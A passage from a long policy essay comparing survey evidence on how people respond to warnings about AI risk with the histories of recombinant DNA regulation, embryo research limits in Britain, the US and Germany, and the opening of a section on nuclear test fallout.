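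The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence on immediate harms was more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such fall. Together, the results make a large distraction effect on individuals unlikely, but they are weak evidence about distraction in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings of catastrophe could still affect political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

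In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would mobilize the public. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about extinction did worst. This method ranks messages but can't show how much any of them changed an opinion, or whether even the top-ranked message would lead someone to act. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can also sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

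A warning of catastrophe can have an effect even if it ranks low. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used did make people take the danger more seriously. The effect of a longer argument is harder to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey before and after the event. They had chosen to attend, and the study had no comparison group, so their answers are a poor guide to how the same arguments would affect the wider public.

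Warnings of catastrophe may also be more persuasive when they follow warnings about more immediate dangers. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), men and women of both ideologies liked a story that began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to emerging problems and finally to catastrophic ones. Focus groups are useful for finding promising messages, but they are too small and informal to measure an effect.

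These tests compare topics more than they compare moral and practical frames. A campaigner can present job losses as an injustice or an economic cost, and extinction as a wrong or an engineering failure. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* comes nearer to testing moral language. It asked US voters about quotations from prominent people without naming the speakers. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's call for those who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and least with a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen. But the survey measured agreement rather than persuasion, and the speakers differed in their views on AI as well as in their language. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach's team measured moral conviction, so their results cannot show whether warnings about AI have the side effects that Kodapanakkal's team found.

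Another experiment suggests that people will support rules without any appeal to right and wrong. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes a study of 993 respondents, some of whom were told that unrestricted AI tools erode quantitative skills. Their beliefs about the tools became 0.43 standard deviations more negative and their support for collective restrictions rose, but their demand for the tools did not change. A parent may well want a rule for everyone but fear that their own child would fall behind by giving up AI alone. The information was still about harm to children, which many parents would consider a moral matter, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a purely practical argument.

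### From readers to legislators

In the experiments by Kodapanakkal's team, participants read one message and answered immediately. The researchers didn't show them the other side's reply or check whether the effects lasted. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that repeated messages might have larger effects, but repetition could also bore people, and a real campaign would meet a counter-campaign. Ryan found that moral conviction still predicted opposition to compromise several weeks after the original survey. This shows that the link between the two attitudes lasted, but it doesn't show that the effect of a message would last.

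The political setting matters too, because once parties take sides on an issue, people may judge a message mainly by who sent it. Kodapanakkal's participants were American internet users judging technologies on which the parties had not yet taken sides. AI was in a similar position in early 2026, when Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) began a survey experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy, noting that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue.

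None of the participants was writing a law. Voters who dislike compromise can influence legislators through elections, and Ryan's example is Indiana's 2012 Republican primary for the US Senate. Voters rejected Richard Lugar, who had won his previous election with 87% of the vote, for Richard Mourdock, a sharp critic of compromise who then lost the seat to a Democrat. However, Ryan did not measure those voters' moral convictions, and legislators have other reasons to bargain or refuse, including party discipline, donors and the need to pass a budget.

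Compromise is also a poor measure of a rule's quality. In the bargaining game, a policy halfway between full use of the hiring algorithm and none counted as a compromise whether or not it prevented discrimination. A legislature that refuses to bargain over a single hazardous use of a technology may pass a better-targeted law than one that accepts a midpoint, which may permit half of the danger and prohibit half of the benefit.

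## Recombinant DNA: rules that scientists kept to laboratory safety

American biologists largely wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA themselves and limited them to laboratory safety. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy ("clone") the result inside bacteria. Some people feared that this would create new diseases, and others that it would lead to the engineering of human beings. The 1976 rules dealt only with the first fear. Officials have revised them many times since, and they never became the subject of a lasting partisan dispute.

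### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that some scientists suspected of causing cancer in people, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him in alarm. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) draws on a 1978 history to describe what happened when Berg presented the plan at a summer school in Sicily soon afterwards. About 80 people argued until midnight, mostly about ethics and the prospect of human engineering, although Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. He dropped the experiment a few months later.

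In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

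The signatories had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records 155 participants, 21 of them journalists. The organizers invited people who were doing or considering such research, along with experts on its hazards. As a result, many of the people judging the experiments wanted to carry them out. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but that most of those present were more excited by the research than afraid of it.

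One of the five subject areas was ethical and legal concerns, but the recommendations covered only safety. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that the organizers deliberately left out the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still speculative. The organizers also excluded weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told the meeting that recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organizers left this out.

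A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. By then, as Cobb notes, the Soviet Union had been using the technique in a secret weapons programme for years. A sentence about weapons in the Asilomar statement would hardly have stopped that programme, but because the participants left weapons out, they ranked the experiments by risk as if everyone using the technique would try to avoid doing harm.

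### Matching containment to the hazard

The main principle in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive or spread outside it. The participants agreed on four levels of containment.

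| Level | Experiments | Examples of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The new organism might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened hosts |
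| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Under the rules, a scientist who wanted to clone random fragments of monkey DNA in bacteria needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Random fragments of frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory, with the safest host available. If the scientist later purified a piece of the monkey DNA, knew what it did and could judge it to be non-toxic, the work on that piece could move to a low-risk laboratory. But if the piece contained a gene for a toxin, nobody was to clone it until better containment existed.

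NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. It named the physical levels P1 to P4, from least to most strict, and the biological levels for *E. coli* EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than 1 in 100 million of the bacteria could pass on the cloned DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so pouring a litre of an EK2 host down a drain might still leave 10,000 survivors, which is why the guidelines combined physical and biological barriers. They were also stricter than Asilomar on the monkey experiment, requiring either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

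The guidelines applied only to DNA that someone had joined in a laboratory, but the precautions they required depended on what that DNA might do.

### The challenge in Cambridge

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a newspaper story alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci and his allies turned a matter of national research policy into one of local public health, over which the city had legal power. At the hearings, Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a recording of the hearings, he tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know their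 abbreviations.

On July 7, 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People. This left-wing scientists' group had no representative at the Asilomar meeting but had sent it an open letter demanding public participation. The council also called for a review board. The city manager decided against filling it with supporters and opponents of the research, according to a City of Cambridge (1976) letter, and appointed residents instead. The seven members included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none of the seven had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

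The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more. The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In its report, it called the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". So although Cambridge had brought new people into the decision, they answered the same safety question as the scientists.

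In February 1977 the council turned the board's advice into law. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban all the research, then joined a 9–0 vote for the ordinance after the amendment failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made NIH's guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, and required at least an EK2 host for all P3 work. It banned anything more hazardous, which ruled out the monkey experiment. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The city would automatically adopt NIH's amendments, but if NIH lowered the containment required for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change.

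The process delayed some research for about seven months in all, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Yet Scheffler found that biotechnology companies came to value the ordinance. In 1980, while considering opening a laboratory in Cambridge, Biogen discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978. Biogen helped the city write new ones, accepting health monitoring and annual inspections in return for a permit it would not have to renew each year. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance, 200 residents turned out to question another company's plans, and the company gave up on the site.

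By 2024, about 90 communities in Greater Boston had their own rules. The region also has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, though regulation may not be what attracted them. Biogen's advisers wanted above all to be near Harvard and MIT, but the company's records show that it preferred a settled, strict rule to the risk of a new fight.

Vellucci's later behaviour suggests that his opposition was never absolute. He voted against the revised ordinance in 1981, but the next year he privately told a company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the firm to come for the jobs and taxes. Someone who thought it wrong to combine the genes of different species would not have welcomed the firm.

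### Congress, the churches and *Splicing Life*

NIH could withhold grants from institutions that broke its guidelines, but it had no such power over companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to fill the gap. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, independent of NIH, to regulate the research. Representative Paul Rogers proposed extending federal standards to private laboratories. Many scientists lobbied against strict legislation, and Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. None of the bills passed.

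Moral objections persisted. Protesters carried a banner linking the work to Hitler's "perfect race", and a biologist appearing on television with Berg warned that the research could lead to the engineering of people. In June 1980, days after the Supreme Court ruled that a living, genetically engineered bacterium could be patented, the leaders of national Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Jimmy Carter. They argued that no part of the government was responsible for the fundamental ethical questions that genetic engineering raised.

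A presidential commission on medical ethics, with Capron as its executive director, replied in 1982 with the report *Splicing Life*. The commission considered the objection that scientists were "playing God" and concluded that genetic engineering was not wrong in itself, though it could have grave consequences. It distinguished between treating a patient's own body cells and making changes that the patient's children would inherit, which raised harder questions. It also recommended permanent public oversight. NIH's advisory committee then began to review the ethics as well as the safety of proposals for human gene therapy.

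The ethical questions put aside at Asilomar reached a public commission seven years later. By then NIH had relaxed many of its laboratory rules. The commission was examining uses in people, so it did not reopen the question of which bacteria belonged in which laboratory.

### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

The Asilomar participants had called their risk classes "interim assignments" and expected to move them up or down as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA it received. Participants in a 1978 workshop at Ascot, England, judged that cloning viral DNA posed a negligible danger to the public. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

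At the end of 1978, NIH revised its rules to exempt some classes of experiment and lower the containment required for many others. It relaxed them further in the early 1980s. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that high school students did some of them. By then, scientists had carried out millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health.

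The safety record of recombinant DNA research is strong evidence about ordinary experiments. If one million similar, independent experiments produce no accidents, and people would have noticed one, the chance of an accident in each is probably below about 3 in a million, the upper limit at 95% confidence. But that average is weak evidence about an unusual experiment, such as one that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily. Some early laboratories also worked under strict containment, so their record is evidence only that the work was safe with those precautions.

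The rules were easier to relax because NIH could amend its guidelines by publishing a notice, while changing a statute would have required another vote in Congress. The people who wanted weaker rules also had influence, since working scientists dominated the advisory committee and the growing biotechnology industry offered jobs. NIH might not have tightened the rules as readily if the evidence had pointed to greater danger, but this was never tested on a large scale.

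It also mattered that the objection was about infection, a risk scientists could test by feeding bacteria to mice. If the rules had rested on a belief that joining the DNA of different species was wrong, lowering a laboratory's required containment level from P3 to P2 would have made no sense to either side.

### What is still in force

NIH's guidelines still apply to laboratories at any institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research, even when another funder supports the project. NIH has also kept expanding them to cover new techniques. NIH (2024) added requirements for gene drives, which make a genetic change spread through a population faster than it would through normal inheritance. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

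In August 2026, NIH proposed a much larger change. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy that would replace the guidelines six months after NIH publishes a final version. The public could comment until October 19. The draft would extend the rules to natural germs that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). It would let one or a few committee members approve low-risk work. It would also stop covering engineered plants, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026).

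The change would make the rules better targeted, because a natural virus can be far more dangerous than an engineered laboratory bacterium. But the rules would still depend partly on how an organism was made. A harmless natural microbe would be exempt, while the same microbe with an added gene would still need approval, though no longer from the full committee.

The federal government has banned funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category of work that makes germs more harmful. Officials used to match containment to risk in this area, but they have moved towards prohibition. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about what is allowed. The original guidelines were much more precise about which experiments they covered.

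### Was the agenda too narrow?

Berg and Singer present the episode as a model of adaptive regulation, in which strict early rules gave way as knowledge grew. At a reunion 25 years after Asilomar, participants agreed that the meeting succeeded only because its organizers limited it to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). They were partly judging their own work, and no comparable meeting tried a wider agenda. But the limit helps explain how people who disagreed about much else could vote on the same document.

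Critics think the scientists were protecting their independence. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes Baltimore in 1974 describing the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". That motive fits both the strictness of the first rules and their later relaxation, because scientists who wanted to keep Congress out had good reason to look cautious. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), written for the 50th anniversary, Hurlbut sees Asilomar's legacy as this approach to self-regulation rather than its specific rules. Cobb adds that no critics from Science for the People attended, and that the few young scientists there said little.

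Scheffler's history complicates both accounts. Scientists kept control of the national guidelines, but Cambridge's residents made them law and extended them to companies, which Congress had failed to do. The city's review is better evidence than Asilomar that people with no stake in the research could agree to the rules. The organizers of the 2025 anniversary meeting seem to have accepted some of the criticism. They invited a broader group and put biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms on the agenda, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

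It is harder to show that the narrow agenda caused later disputes. Torgersen (2004), in *The real and perceived risks of genetically modified organisms*, argues that European regulators made the conflict over engineered food worse by considering only risk. When safety is the only legal ground for objection, people who are worried about who benefits, or about the future of farming, have to argue about safety instead, and new safety evidence doesn't settle the dispute. This mechanism is plausible, but Torgersen also notes that these foods met much less resistance in the United States, where the restriction to safety began. Asilomar's agenda alone therefore can't explain the European conflict.

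## Embryo research: Britain's 14-day limit and America's funding ban

The scientists at Asilomar could leave ethics off the agenda because infection was a serious worry. Legislators dealing with human embryo research had to address ethics, because an experiment on an embryo in a dish endangers nobody else and the main objection is that it destroys the embryo. Britain licensed the research for the first 14 days of development. The United States withheld federal funding but left the research legal under federal law, and Germany made it a crime.

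### Why the Warnock committee chose 14 days

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. Four years later the British government asked Mary Warnock's committee to recommend rules for IVF and embryo research. Nearly 300 organizations and individuals working in the field submitted evidence, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) examined the organizations' submissions and found no consensus on the embryo's moral status. Few of the organizations made philosophical arguments, and many discussed only the science.

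The committee's 16 members disagreed too. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The majority considered how people ought to treat an embryo and avoided the question of when a person begins to exist. The Biomedical Scientist's *when are we human* quotes their conclusion that research should continue but that the embryo's "special status" called for "stringent controls and monitoring".

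They then had to decide when the research must stop. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the British Medical Association had suggested 14. The committee chose 14 because the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis, appears at about day 15. Until then, an embryo can split into identical twins, so it is hard to regard as a particular individual. Warnock also wanted a limit that could be counted, and a number of days met that requirement.

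Hammond-Browning calls the committee's approach utilitarian because it weighed the embryo against the expected benefits of research. But that describes only the part of the recommendation that covers the first 14 days, since the committee refused to consider benefits after that. A strict utilitarian would have no obvious reason to stop at 14 days, when an embryo cannot feel anything and the research might still be useful.

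### From a near ban to a free vote

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran MP, that would have banned research on embryos. The bill would have let doctors create an embryo for a named woman with a minister's permission, although PET, a charity that grew out of the campaign to protect the research, says it would have made IVF illegal too. An adviser to a later parliamentary committee recalls in an essay for PET that the bill failed because opponents kept speaking until its time ran out. Embryo research therefore survived because Powell's bill was not a government bill and had little parliamentary time, even though supporters of the research had not won the argument.

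Scientists, doctors and patients organized over the next five years. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary authority that inspected and licensed laboratories before any law required it. In *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990*, Bigg describes how the case for research took shape, concentrating on McLaren, a developmental biologist who had sat on Warnock's committee. Supporters began to call the embryo in its first 14 days a "pre-embryo". Critics disputed the term, and it could not settle what people owed the embryo. Supporters could also point to a new technique, preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which lets couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease by testing embryos before pregnancy. Doctors reported the first pregnancies from it in April 1990, a few days before the decisive vote in the Commons.

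The government had drafted two versions of the main clause, one banning research and one allowing it for up to 14 days. The parties let MPs vote as they wished, and the Commons voted to allow research by 364 to 193. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the reversal to scientists presenting a united front while religious groups were increasingly divided.

Between the two votes, the number of MPs against research fell by only 45, while the number in favour rose by 298. An election in 1987 had replaced some MPs, so we can't tell from the totals how many people changed their minds. But the campaign seems to have gained more from MPs who had not voted in 1985 than from converting opponents. Each party had members on both sides, so neither Labour nor the Conservatives had a reason to promise repeal.

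### Turning the compromise into something inspectors could check

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 turned the embryo's special status, a moral idea that inspectors can't check, into a time limit that they can check by comparing dates in a laboratory's records. It banned keeping an embryo after a biological marker, the primitive streak, appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days from the mixing of egg and sperm, not counting time in the freezer. If a scientist freezes an embryo after five days and thaws it a year later, nine days remain.

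Keeping an embryo beyond 14 days is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Within the limit, the new regulator, the HFEA, must approve each project. Researchers must show that their work serves a purpose listed in the law, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage, and that they can't do it without human embryos. The people whose eggs and sperm produced the embryos must consent. Parliament also barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA or holding most of its seats, whereas working scientists dominated NIH's committee on recombinant DNA.

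Parliament has since revised the law but kept the 14-day limit. In 2001 it added research on serious disease to the permitted purposes, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells, the cells of an early embryo that can turn into any tissue. Four years later a Commons committee reviewed the whole subject and called Warnock's approach "the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution", according to the text in Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005). Parliament kept the limit again when it made major changes to the Act in 2008.

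### America's ban on federal money

An American government advisory board had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock's committee did. The government never acted on the proposal and let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules required the board's approval for any grant involving IVF, so federal funding for such research stopped. Fertility clinics funded their growth with patients' fees instead, with little federal supervision.

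Congress removed the requirement for the board's approval in 1993. But in 1996 it passed the Dickey–Wicker amendment, named after two Republican congressmen, which prohibits federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The amendment is a rider, a condition attached to the bill that funds the health department, so Congress must renew it each year to keep it in force. It has done so under presidents of both parties.

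The amendment binds only people who want federal money. A company, or a university using private donations, can destroy embryos in research without breaking federal law, although some states prohibit it. A fertility clinic can discard the embryos its patients no longer need. No federal statute limits how long anyone may keep an embryo alive in a laboratory. The amendment therefore spares taxpayers from paying for something that many of them think is wrong, but it is a poor way to protect embryos. It also leaves the government with no system for licensing or inspecting private research.

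In 1998 scientists in Wisconsin, using private money, became the first to grow stem cells from human embryos. The cells multiply indefinitely, forming what biologists call a line, so one destroyed embryo can supply many laboratories for years. The health department's lawyers decided that the cells were not embryos, and that the government could pay for research on them as long as it did not pay for the step that destroyed the embryo.

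President George W. Bush accepted this distinction in August 2001 but added a cut-off date. Federal money could support work only on lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", as he put it. The administration counted more than 60 such lines, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Congress twice passed bipartisan bills to expand the policy, and Bush vetoed them.

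President Barack Obama removed the cut-off date in 2009. NIH then accepted new lines if they came from embryos that fertility patients no longer needed and had donated. Obama could not change the amendment, so scientists still had to make the lines with non-federal money. Opponents sued, arguing that research on the cells was inseparable from destroying the embryos. A judge halted the funding in 2010, and an appeals court restored it. Laboratories that had planned their work around federal grants had worked under three policies in under ten years, though the statute had not changed. Economists have tried to measure how much research was lost as a result.

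The policy changed again in January 2026, when NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines while it studied whether other methods could replace them (NIH, 2026). It set no end date for the pause. Scientists can still use federal money to work on the 503 lines NIH had already approved, and the ban on using it to make new lines remains. HealthDay's *nih ends funding for research using human fetal tissue* (2026) reports that, a day before the pause, NIH ended funding for research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, reviving a policy from President Donald Trump's first term.

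The administration gave technical reasons for the pause. In HHS's *NIH Proposes Embryonic Stem Cell Research Shift to Put Patients First* (2026), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. describes a duty to move beyond "practices becoming obsolete". Some evidence supports this. Scientists can now return adult cells to a state resembling that of embryonic cells, NIH's support for these substitutes is growing, and the agency had approved no new embryonic line since December 2023. But falling demand is a weak reason to stop reviewing applications, since a few applications would take little work to review.

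The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that the substitutes can't do everything embryonic cells can, and that trials of treatments for diabetes and Parkinson's disease use embryonic cells. According to PET's *stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, the society also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed". That is probably close to true but slightly overstated, because a laboratory has less reason to make a new cell line if federally funded scientists can't use it. It also doesn't address the moral objection that it is wrong to benefit from the destruction of embryos, which applies even if withdrawing federal funding saves none.

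### Germany's cut-off date

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also passed in 1990, prohibits using an embryo for any purpose other than its own survival. Scientists who break it face up to three years in prison. The law also bars doctors from fertilizing more eggs than they intend to transfer to the woman in one cycle, so that few spare embryos exist. Unlike the American rule, it covers private laboratories and fertility clinics.

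The German law did not cover stem cells already made abroad. In 2002 parliament banned importing them too, except for lines made before January 1 of that year. To import those, a researcher needs a permit and must show that the work is important and that no alternative would do. The cutoff date was meant to keep German demand from leading anyone to destroy an embryo, which was also the logic of Bush's policy.

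The old stem cell lines gradually became less useful, and in 2008 the German parliament moved the cut-off date to May 1, 2007, by 346 votes to 228 in a free vote. This kept the ban politically stable and gave researchers better material. But a cut-off date works only if foreign laboratories expect it to stay fixed. Now that parliament has moved it once, they have some reason to think they may later be able to supply German customers with a line they make today.

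| | Britain | United States (federal rules) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that destroys embryos | Legal with a licence, up to 14 days | No federal money, otherwise legal | A crime |
| Fertility clinics | Licensed and inspected | Outside the funding ban | Under the same Act |
| Work on existing stem-cell lines | Legal | Federal money for 503 approved lines | Legal with a permit, for imported lines made before May 2007 |

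### Was 14 days arbitrary?

A commentary in PET's *should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* calls the last point at which an embryo can twin an odd basis for such an important rule, because an embryo in a research laboratory will never become one baby, let alone two. The commentary adds that many people defend the limit because they believe the nervous system starts to form at 14 days. The Warnock report stated that the first groove of the nervous system appears by day 17.

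These are good objections to the claim that biology dictated the number. If the aim was to avoid causing pain, 14 days is many weeks too early. The limit fits the aim of protecting a distinct individual fairly well, but only for people who accept that individuality is what matters. Warnock could defend the limit without showing that 14 was the one correct number, because she thought that a society with strong and conflicting feelings about embryos needed a definite barrier, and that only a fixed limit could prevent a slippery slope. Speed limits are justified in the same way. A limit of 30 miles an hour that drivers and police can read is safer than an instruction to drive sensibly, even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed.

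The analogy fails for people who reject the activity altogether. Someone who thinks an embryo has the same right to life as a child sees no compromise in a law that allows it to be destroyed on day 13. Some philosophers, by contrast, thought Warnock had conceded too much to public feeling by restricting useful research to protect something that can't experience harm. The 14-day limit gave Parliament an option that a majority could support, but it didn't reconcile either group, and the losing side went on opposing it through ordinary politics.

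### When scientists reached the limit

The 14-day limit began to matter in practice in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States first kept embryos alive for as long as 13 days. PET's *the 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the uk* records that some commentators immediately asked whether to extend the limit. The American team also ended its experiments within the limit. No federal law required it to, but professional guidelines had brought the British limit to the United States.

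In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor doubts that the 14-day limit was ever a moral constraint. She argues that scientists accepted it while it didn't restrict their work, and asked to extend it once they could use the extra time. She suspects it was a "pragmatic symbol" to reassure the public.

Smajdor is right that the rule's long survival proves less than its admirers tend to assume. But the main dispute in 1990 was over whether to allow the research at all, and Parliament allowed it five years after the Commons had voted to ban it. The licences, consent rules and criminal penalties also applied from the start. Those parts of the settlement have had a real test, while the limit has had one only since 2016. Since then, researchers have campaigned to change the limit but have not broken it.

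### From 14 days to 28 or 30

Between the third and fourth weeks, the embryo forms the beginnings of its heart, brain and spinal cord. Many miscarriages and birth defects may start in this period, but scientists can hardly observe it. They can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies, but few women end a pregnancy this early, or even know they are pregnant. The main argument for a 28-day limit is that it would let scientists study this period. The Dutch government's health advisers recommended that limit in 2023, and the HFEA supported it the following year.

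On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics went slightly further and recommended 30 days, to give researchers more scope to study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Scientists would have to justify a time limit for each project, up to that maximum, and the HFEA would make it an enforceable condition of the licence. Inspectors could still check compliance by comparing dates, but the HFEA would have a harder judgement to make before the work began, because it would have to decide whether each proposed limit was justified.

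Only Parliament can change the law, so the legal limit is still 14 days. The Council based its advice partly on a UK-wide public dialogue, described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). The stem-cell scientist Norah Fogarty, commenting for the Science Media Centre, says that 110 people took part in the dialogue's citizens' summit, a normal number for such an exercise, and that the organizers deliberately included minorities and people with experience of the treatments. Smajdor objects that participants heard about the benefits from the scientists who would gain from a longer limit, and that earlier promises of stem-cell cures now look exaggerated. A dialogue of this kind can show what people conclude after hearing the evidence, but their conclusions are less reliable if the forecasts they heard were inaccurate.

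The new proposal also has a different kind of justification. Warnock's committee argued that an embryo had no settled individual identity before the limit, while the Council's announcement mainly describes what scientists could learn. By day 30, an embryo has a beating heart. People who supported the old limit because they thought no individual yet existed could reasonably reject the new one. Opponents who predicted in 1990 that scientists would ask for more can say they were right, though a good law should also be open to revision by Parliament.

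Counting days may not work at all for a newer kind of research, in which scientists get stem cells to organize themselves into structures resembling an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel reported models that looked much like a 14-day embryo after about a week of growth. The models had no fertilization date to count from and had skipped some of the usual stages. British regulators have treated such models as outside the 1990 Act, leaving researchers to follow a voluntary code drawn up in 2024.

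The biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues have since proposed an ethical framework for these models, introduced in Starr (2026), *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* A rule based on how a model was made would exempt even a perfect copy of an embryo. Basing the rule on its features would avoid that, but legislators would have to say which features matter. Warnock's committee was able to write a workable law partly because it chose a date instead.

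## Nuclear power and nuclear test fallout

The most durable rule to come out of the campaigns against radiation was the 1963 treaty under which the countries that signed it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air. Like Britain's 14-day limit, it was easy to check. The campaign against nuclear power had wider aims and less stable results. Several European countries banned new reactors or closed old ones and later reversed those policies, while the United States tightened its regulations but never passed a national ban.

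### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over the Pacific with more than twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. One of the 23 crew died within months. Tests also spread strontium-90 around the world. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth.

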